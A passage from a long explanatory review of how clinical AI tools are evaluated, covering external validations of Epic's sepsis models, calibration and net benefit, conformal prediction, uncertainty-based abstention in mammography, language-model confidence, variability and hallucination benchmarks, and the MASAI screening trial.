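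Yang and colleagues also separate this problem from data leakage, in which a model gets information that did not yet exist at the time of prediction, such as a discharge code. A lactate order is already in the record by then, so it would pass a check for leakage. A tool that sorts patients after their first tests can reasonably use the order, but a tool sold as an early warning has to work without it. An early-warning tool that relies on the order may also fail in a hospital with different ordering habits.

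### From 0.63 to 0.92

Epic's sepsis model also performed poorly at some hospitals outside Michigan. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of version 1, covering 922,754 encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Two of the studies come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so they are not independent. The third covers nine other hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. With that much variation, the pooled average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients who are already very ill.

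Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the meta-analysis mostly covers first-generation models. Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 in 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it locally. They set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

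| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

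Version 2 outperformed version 1 everywhere. On the same encounters, version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and PPVs between 7% and 14%. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

Staff would still have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each sepsis case that develops within 12 hours. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour unless a blood count was available, and they left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed almost a third of the sepsis cases (last row of the table), and the AUROC does not cover them.

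All four systems were already using the model's alerts in care. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, the alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch and noted that version 1 had already triggered alerts in the same way. This makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

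### What counts as sepsis, and as a prediction

No laboratory test can determine who has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying one of several sets of rules to patient records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 of a sepsis prediction model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and scored the same predictions against three of these sets of rules.

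The model's AUROC was 0.94 under SEP-1, the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting. It was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the research definition used to train the model, and 0.85 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance. A vendor could accurately report any of the three. Although SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, a larger share of alarms were false under it than under Sepsis-3, with a PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity of 0.16 against 0.24. SEP-1 also counted only 1.2% of encounters as sepsis, while Sepsis-3 counted 2.9%.

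Dutta and colleagues found that cutting off predictions at the first culture or antibiotic order made little difference to performance, but cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition from 0.89 to 0.75. The lactate result fits poorly with their conclusion that performance did not significantly degrade before clinicians recognised sepsis.

How a model is evaluated can matter even more than the definition. Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, and most studies reduce these to one score per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with evaluating the predictions hour by hour, in 31,951 hospitalisations at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. At the same threshold,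 there were 6 false alerts for every true one with the first method and 24 with the second.

Per-patient scoring treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For a patient who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the 8 hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays were mostly short, with a median of 4.7 hours, because the study included people who visited the emergency department and went home, so there was little time for a false alarm.

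In Kamran and colleagues' study of admitted patients, the same convention probably lowered the model's measured performance, since the patients without sepsis stayed for days. It may also explain some of the variation in Wong and colleagues' results. The two health systems with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, also had the shortest typical stays, at about five hours.

The 0.62, too, is only one measure of the model's performance. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction over a 12-hour horizon. They pooled all predictions, whereas Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which probably makes the task harder because it compares patients at the same stage. The Tufts hospitals had also not retrained the model. The per-prediction figures are closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts will experience, while the per-patient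 ones are more useful to a manager deciding which patients to put on a watch list for their whole stay.

### Averages over unlike patients

An overall AUROC can be higher than the AUROC in the patients who matter most. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Patients admitted through the emergency department accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases, and among them the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Much of the overall AUROC comes from ranking people who need a hospital bed above people who don't, much as the pneumonia network ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. By location, the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next 8 hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

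Age has a similar effect. In the Tufts data, patients over 69 accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases, but the model's AUROC for them was 0.75, compared with 0.86 overall. At the study's threshold, the model flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it raised almost no false alarms but missed 65% of the cases. Hospitals normally apply a single threshold to everyone, so it is too sensitive for older patients and not sensitive enough for younger ones.

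The sepsis studies did not find worse performance in Black patients. At Tufts the AUROC was 0.89 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients, and Wong and colleagues found no major differences by race beyond those associated with how common sepsis was. However, these audits could miss a disparity because their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient whom clinicians never tested or treated counts as not having sepsis. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the model can miss those cases too and still score well. The algorithm Obermeyer studied had a similar problem because it used cost as a measure of need.

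### A model that travelled well

Moving a model to a new hospital doesn't always worsen its performance. Duke University trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network that processes a patient's data in sequence, on records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in care since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. These visits were in a different state, type of hospital and decade from the training data, and took place during a pandemic. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at every site.

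*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the study's preprint, reports a PPV between 16% and 24% with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, about the same as for Epic's version 2. The site with the highest AUROC had the lowest PPV. At a threshold that caught 84% of cases, the busiest department would have received 29 alerts a day, four out of five of them false. The preprint gives inconsistent AUROCs for the model at Duke, 0.882 and 0.943 in one place and 0.83 in another, so it is hard to say whether performance held steady or rose, but it clearly didn't fall sharply.

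Some of this success may come from the setting. Valan and colleagues studied only the first 36 hours after arrival in an emergency department, where Epic's model also does best. They applied Duke's definition of sepsis in Ohio, so the label did not change between hospitals. That definition requires a blood-culture order, and the inputs include medications given, so the model may be partly predicting what doctors will do next. Valan and colleagues did not report how the model performed before the first order. Several of them also work at Duke.

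### Does local training solve the problem?

Retraining on a hospital's own records should help with differences in the mix of patients, in prevalence and in local habits. The success of version 2 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier design problems when it added local training, and Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy for comparison. The untuned copy at Tufts had a per-patient AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four tuned ones. This doesn't prove that tuning is useless, because the hospitals differ and Tufts used a simpler measure of organ damage. Nobody has yet published a comparison of tuned and untuned copies on the same patients.

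Tuning a model to a single hospital service has had mixed results. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (2026) describes a model that identifies sepsis after discharge, which is easier than predicting it. Separate versions were trained for three hospital services, but only the emergency version did better than the general one. A specialised model has fewer cases to learn from, which can cancel out the benefit of matching the service more closely.

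Small hospitals face the same trade-off. Mass General Brigham matched each of the model's inputs to its own records and trained on about 250,000 encounters. Its two smallest hospitals, of a type that serves rural areas, had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months, so on their own they would have very little data to train on. Valan and colleagues point out that local tuning also takes expertise, staff and computing.

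Training a model on a hospital's own data can't correct bad labels. If the hospital's doctors tend to recognise sepsis late, a model trained on their orders will learn to recognise it late too. Local training also weakens the evidence from other hospitals, because each hospital ends up with a model that nobody else has tested. Even the alert threshold doesn't transfer, since a score of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory needed a score of 37.

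Local training therefore moves much of the work to the hospital, which then has to check the result. Wong, Dutta and Patel and their colleagues all recommend local validation or adjustment, and Epic agrees. The cheapest useful check is a silent trial of a few months, scored against the hospital's own definition of sepsis and restricted to predictions made before anyone ordered a test. A rural hospital might collect only fifty cases in that time, enough to notice a very high rate of false alarms but too few to tell an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.85.

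## When can a single prediction be relied on?

A silent trial measures average performance, but a doctor has to make decisions about individual patients. If the software gives a patient a 20% risk, the doctor needs to know whether about a fifth of patients with that score turn out to have the condition, and whether a 20% risk is high enough to justify treatment. A good AUROC doesn't show that the 20% figure is accurate, because it measures only how well the software ranks patients by risk.

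### From ranking to risk

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between ranking patients and predicting their risk with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced cancer operation and a more conservative one. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but understated their risk on average. Its estimates added up to about 353 expected cancers, so the observed number was 1.23 times the expected number.

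That ratio is the simplest measure of calibration, but it can look perfect when errors cancel out, as when a model overstates high risks and understates low ones. A calibration plot reveals such errors. The evaluator sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into perhaps ten equal groups, and plots the share of each group that had the outcome against the group's average prediction. Points on the diagonal mean predictions match outcomes. ADNEX's curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal, so its predictions were too low at nearly every level of risk.

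Two numbers summarise most of the plot. They come from fitting this equation to the test patients, where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is b. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out about as much as they should be, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and a positive value means the predictions are too low on average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81, so its predictions had about the right spread but were too low on average.

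The same equation can correct the model's predictions. A hospital estimates a, and also b if it has enough patients, then applies the equation to every new prediction. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.81, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 20%. This recalibration leaves the order of the patients and the AUROC unchanged. Because it estimates only one or two numbers, it needs far fewer local cases than retraining, but it can't correct a model whose predictions are too low for older patients and too high for younger ones. Van Calster and colleagues consider it practically unachievable for a model to be right for every combination of inputs. Even a well-calibrated prediction of 20% therefore describes the group of patients who share that score, and a particular patient's risk may be higher or lower.

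The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one figure. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% contributes 0.64 to the average if she has the condition and 0.04 if she doesn't. A model that gives everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the condition and 0.09 when a tenth do, so Brier scores from hospitals with different prevalence are not comparable.

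Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, want researchers to check calibration near the risk at which clinicians change their decision, as well as overall. If doctors treat anyone with a risk above 10%, a patient whose predicted risk is 8% when it should have been 16% will wrongly go untreated, whereas a prediction of 80% that should have been 90% leads to the same treatment.

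### Is the prediction worth acting on?

Net benefit measures whether decisions based on a model are better than a simple rule such as treating everyone. It starts from p, the risk at which a clinician would be equally willing to treat or not. Someone who sets p at 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a correct detection. With TP true alarms and FP false alarms among n patients:

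Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The test from the opening section gave 56 true and 93 false alarms per 1,000 patients in the clinic where 7% had the condition. At p = 10%, its net benefit is 0.056 − 0.093 × 1/9, or 0.046. That is as good as finding 46 sick patients per 1,000 with no false alarms.

| Net benefit at p = 10% | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients the model flags | 0.046 | −0.003 |
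| Treat everyone | −0.033 | −0.100 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

In the clinic with fewer sick patients, using the same test is slightly worse than treating no one, because the PPV there is about 7%, which is below p, and net benefit is positive only when the PPV is higher than p.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a large net benefit either. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX would have spared 296 women with benign tumours an advanced operation and missed 20 women with cancer. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the 296 avoided operations. The net benefit is 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman the advanced operation. The advantage is small because about half of these women had cancer, so operating on all was already a reasonable policy.

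The result depends on a value judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Clinicians surveyed in several countries chose thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds. Poor calibration can also cause harm. If a model predicts a 6% risk for women whose actual risk is 12%, surgeons who follow the 10% rule will withhold the advanced operation even though the women's actual risk calls for it.

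### A set of answers with a known hit rate

In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a model's predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data that more data can't remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A common way to detect such gaps is to train several versions of a model and see where they disagree, though this takes extra computing. Marconi and Cabitza searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of articles in nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found that only 0.3% of machine learning articles dealt with uncertainty, though a search limited to those fields will have missed some.

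Conformal prediction is a way to express uncertainty that works with any model. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. For a diagnostic model and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Set aside 999 patients with known diagnoses who played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each of them a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model thought the correct diagnosis unlikely.
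3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 900th, as the cut-off. With other numbers, round the position up.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 900th score is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient a 62% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure and 8% of a lung clot, the list would contain pneumonia and heart failure.

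The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the new patient could just as well have been any of the calibration cases. Her score is then equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible positions among theirs. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 900, and whenever it does, the correct diagnosis is on her list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but it fails under dataset shift, so a cut-off from one hospital comes with no guarantee at another.

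Conformal prediction produces lists of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, but a poor model needs long lists to reach that rate. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) applied the method to two small open language models on multiple-choice questions. Coverage, the share of lists that contained the right answer, was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. At 90% coverage, however, the average list from Qwen2.5-7B contained 63% of the options on the English questions, and about a quarter of its lists contained every option. For the weaker Jais-adapted-7B on Arabic questions, the average was 89%. Lists chosen at random would need to contain 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so the Jais lists carried almost no information.

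The guarantee is also only an average over all patients. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 60% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 93.3% of everyone else, overall coverage is about 90% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3%). The hospital would meet its target even though the lists omitted the right diagnosis for two in five patients in the smaller group. A separate cut-off for each group can fix this if someone has identified the group beforehand and it has enough calibration cases.

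The coverage a hospital gets depends partly on which patients happen to be among the calibration cases, and it varies more when there are fewer cases. With 999 cases, coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%, but with 50 it could easily be 85% or 95%.

### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

A clinic can also use uncertainty to choose which cases the model handles. Under abstention, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and a person handles the rest. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the cases the model answers but leaves more work for staff. In Mariya's test, Qwen got 43.9% of the English questions wrong when it answered all of them. When it answered only the fifth it was most confident about, it got 9.8% of those wrong, but people would have to answer the other four-fifths.

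Breast screening suits this approach because most mammograms are normal and, in much of Europe, two radiologists read each one. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* describes a Dutch study that Verboom and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2025. Their model produced a probability of cancer and a measure of that probability's uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the model's decision on whether to recall the woman for more tests was used without a radiologist's reading. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers simulated this on 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht. The data included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result.

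*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists would have had to read 61.9% of the examinations, with cancer detection and recalls at about the same level as when two radiologists read every examination. The model was more accurate on the cases it marked as certain, where it came close to the two radiologists. This is the most important result for abstention, because handing over uncertain cases would gain nothing if the model were wrong just as often when it was certain.

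The Dutch study used stored images from 2003 to 2018, so no woman was recalled or sent home because of the model. If the model would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, nobody did the extra tests that might have shown which was right. The study included 366 cancers, so it could also have missed a small loss of detection. In RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, Verboom said a prospective trial would be the ideal next step to see how much reading time the approach saves.

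Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective test of a related approach. Radiologists skipped the mammograms that the AI classed as low risk, about two-thirds of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. The system sorted women by risk, not by certainty, so the test doesn't show that Verboom's certainty measure would work in practice. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the workload saved depends on where the operator sets the threshold. A vendor's claim to cut reading by 40% or 60% is therefore incomplete without the numbers of missed cancers and recalls at the same setting.

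### How well confidence matches accuracy in language models

Unlike a risk score, a language model's text answer doesn't come with a probability. A user can ask the model for a numerical confidence, or a developer with access can read the probability the model assigned to its answer. These two numbers can differ widely, and neither is necessarily calibrated. Qwen assigned a probability above 99% to its answer on 68.9% of Mariya's English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were correct.

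*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to answer 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and give a confidence figure for each answer. It then repeated the test with the correct option replaced by "insufficient information".

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Chose "insufficient information" when the right answer was missing |
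|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% |

GPT-5's confidence closely matched its accuracy on the ordinary questions, while the other models were overconfident, Mistral severely so. When the right answer was missing, GPT-5 chose a wrong one more often than GPT-4o did, but it did so with confidence above 80% on only 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

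The missing-answer test is harsher than it looks, because "insufficient information" was not strictly true. The questions still contained everything needed to work out the answer, which just wasn't among the options. A model that picks the nearest option in an exam might still ask for more details about a patient with gaps in her history. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also count it as a failure that confidence barely fell when they added warnings that details might be missing. But there was little reason for it to fall, since they had removed nothing from those questions and accuracy held steady.

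Newer large models seem better calibrated than their predecessors. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses general rather than medical questions, reports expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The error fell from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human tester still had the lowest error. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.344, so a hospital that switches to a cheaper version of a model can't assume its confidence figures are as good.

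Results on medical images are worse. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) gave three low- to mid-priced models photographs of 78 skin conditions and asked for diagnoses with a confidence from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's first diagnosis matched the consensus of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, about as often as a third dermatologist's did (28.6%). But all three models' confidence ratings were too high and essentially unrelated to the difficulty of the case. A clinic that referred only the low-confidence cases to a dermatologist would be choosing patients almost at random. The sample is small and leans towards hard cases, and the most capable models might do better.

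A larger model isn't necessarily better calibrated on images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found overconfidence in all the open models it covered, whatever their size. Training can improve calibration, though. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues cut the calibration error of two small open models by at least 60% without losing accuracy.

Correcting confidence after training is easier still. Mariya divided the models' raw scores by a single fitted number, a method called temperature scaling, and removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. Jais's confidence was then well calibrated but nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.6), because almost all its answers had a confidence close to its low average accuracy. AUROC therefore matters as well as calibration error when confidence is used to choose which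 answers to check.

### The same patient, asked twice

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A stable average score can hide this variation. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on clinical tasks such as predicting whether an intensive-care patient will die within 24 hours. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points across runs. But only 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the test and set-up, received the same score in all five runs, so the quality of the answers to the rest depended on the run.

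Differences between runs matter more when a model can place orders. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models five times on each of 50 simulated tasks in a hospital record system. At a setting that allows considerable randomness, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and in 28 it recorded a different code, value or dose. The benchmark's pass-or-fail grading often did not reflect these differences. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs were graded as fails, although the model's actions differed materially between them.

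Turning the randomness almost off reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Llama still gave different orders when a task was repeated in 11 of 21 tasks, and the other model, Qwen3 4B, did so in 3 of 20. Both models failed most of the tasks, so these rates can't be applied to stronger models, but they show that a hospital should repeat each test and compare the orders themselves.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on reworded medical questions. It generated ten rewordings of each of 200 questions and discarded any that changed the clinical meaning. Models with medical training did not reliably give more stable answers. Changes in confidence were only weakly related to changes in the answer, so confidence was a poor warning sign. Irrelevant details can have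 a similar effect. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (MCML, 2026) describes tests in which models often made mistakes after a patient with a minor rash mentioned a father's recent heart attack.

Stronger models can also answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a general rather than medical test, measures both accuracy on a single try and consistency across repeated tries and variants of a question. At its maximum setting, Claude Fable 5.2 scored from 73.7% to 100%, depending on the measure. Asking a model the same question several times is therefore a useful check. Disagreement among the answers is a good reason to look further, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

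### Invented facts

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) defines a medical hallucination as output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision. Among the 11 models compared, the typical general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, and the typical medical model 51.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 87.6% to over 97% when prompted to reason step by step. In a survey of 70 clinicians, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination.

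Newer models still add details that are not in the documents they process. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four of them on images of Indian outpatient prescriptions. Based on the reported totals, each model had about 600 runs.

| Model | Invented entries per run | Of which about medication |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 2.28 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.06 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.69 | 0.92 |

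Even the best model invented about three medication entries for every four runs. GPT-5.6 invented fewer entries in total than Gemini 3.1 Pro but more medication entries, so a hospital that compares only the totals could choose the more dangerous model. These rates apply to reading prescriptions and can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' percentages, which come from different tasks.

Automatic scoring can miss such errors. Many benchmarks, including HealthBench, grade free text with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers written by OpenAI's o3, inserted one clinical error into each, and graded both versions. The score often did not change. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference. Clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, and 80%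 of their reviews concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

Rubrics caught errors that contradicted a fact they listed, but often missed errors their writers had not anticipated. The general-purpose models' higher scores on HealthBench are therefore weak evidence that they invent fewer facts than clinical tools. Farrow and colleagues caught more errors by adding criteria for known types of error and by checking answers against retrieved sources. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers, so someone with clinical knowledge would still have to judge which flagged answers contained real errors.

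## What evidence shows that a system helps patients?

A well-calibrated risk score or an answer free of invented facts helps a patient only if it leads someone to act differently, in time, and the action works. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year and its alert catches 600 of them. Clinicians will already be treating most of the 600. A 2021 Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model found that about a fifth of the septic patients the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. At that rate, the alert could help 120 of the 600. If clinicians act on half of those 120 alerts, and earlier treatment saves one patient in 20, the alert prevents three deaths a year. A better model that catches 700 cases would prevent 3.5, while getting clinicians to act on every alert from the old model would prevent six.

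### From stored cases to randomised trials

Accuracy studies cover only the first step of that calculation. To learn about the rest, researchers have to show the output to staff and compare patients' outcomes. A before-and-after study compares patients treated before a hospital introduced the tool with those treated later. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients or clinicians get the tool.

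| Type of study | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Poor ranking or calibration on stored cases | Shortcuts that also work in the test data |
| External validation | Shortcuts and dataset shift | Late or missing values in live records |
| Silent trial | Faults in the live data, too many alerts | How staff respond to the output |
| Before-and-after study | Staff who ignore the tool, slower care | Other changes over the same period |
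| Randomised trial | A lack of benefit, common harms | Rare harms, late effects, results elsewhere or with a later version |

The earlier studies are needed even if a randomised trial follows. If patients do no better with a tool, the trial alone may not show whether the model was wrong, the alerts came late or the staff ignored them.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies that reported deaths. The risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% CI 0.71 to 0.91). Nine studies also reported admissions to intensive care, which did not clearly change.

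The 19% figure is an association, and alerts may not have caused all of it. A hospital that installs an alert often retrains its staff at the same time. The alert can also change which patients count as having sepsis. For example, a hospital might have 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 die. After the alert arrives, doctors also diagnose 25 mild cases that they used to overlook, and all 25 survive, as they would have anyway. Mortality falls from 20% to 16%, a relative reduction of 20%, even though the alert saved no lives. Any study that counts only diagnosed patients is open to this error.

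Version 1 of Epic's sepsis alert may often have come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and found a median lead time of 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis. The 80% interval ran from almost seven hours after onset to 12 hours before it.

A hospital that already has a rule-based alert, such as one triggered by fever and a fast pulse, also needs to know whether its patients would do better with Epic's alert. The pooled figure measures the effect of having any alert system rather than none, so the hospital can't use it to compare the two.

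### The MASAI trial

Breast screening has much firmer evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, names breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. The main breast screening trial is MASAI, from Sweden, whose primary result appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 from the analysis (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

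In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, including any found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a more demanding test than counting cancers found at screening, because a programme can raise that count by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

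| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% CI) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above, mostly larger than 2 cm | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A, usually the least aggressive type | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

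MASAI was a non-inferiority trial that tested whether screening with fewer human readings was unacceptably worse, which the researchers had defined as 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about two times in five (p = 0.41). The difference was roughly 11 cancers among nearly 106,000 women.

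Much of the coverage missed that the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) said that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction", and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported "significant decreases". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. There were also fewer invasive, larger and more aggressive interval cancers with AI, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively.

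The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is easy to overinterpret. According to the panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If interval cancers are counted as missed cases, sensitivity with AI is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), which matches the reported 80.5%. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, and would have fallen by about 0.6 even at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Some were probably slow-growing tumours that are better treated early, and others might never have caused symptoms.

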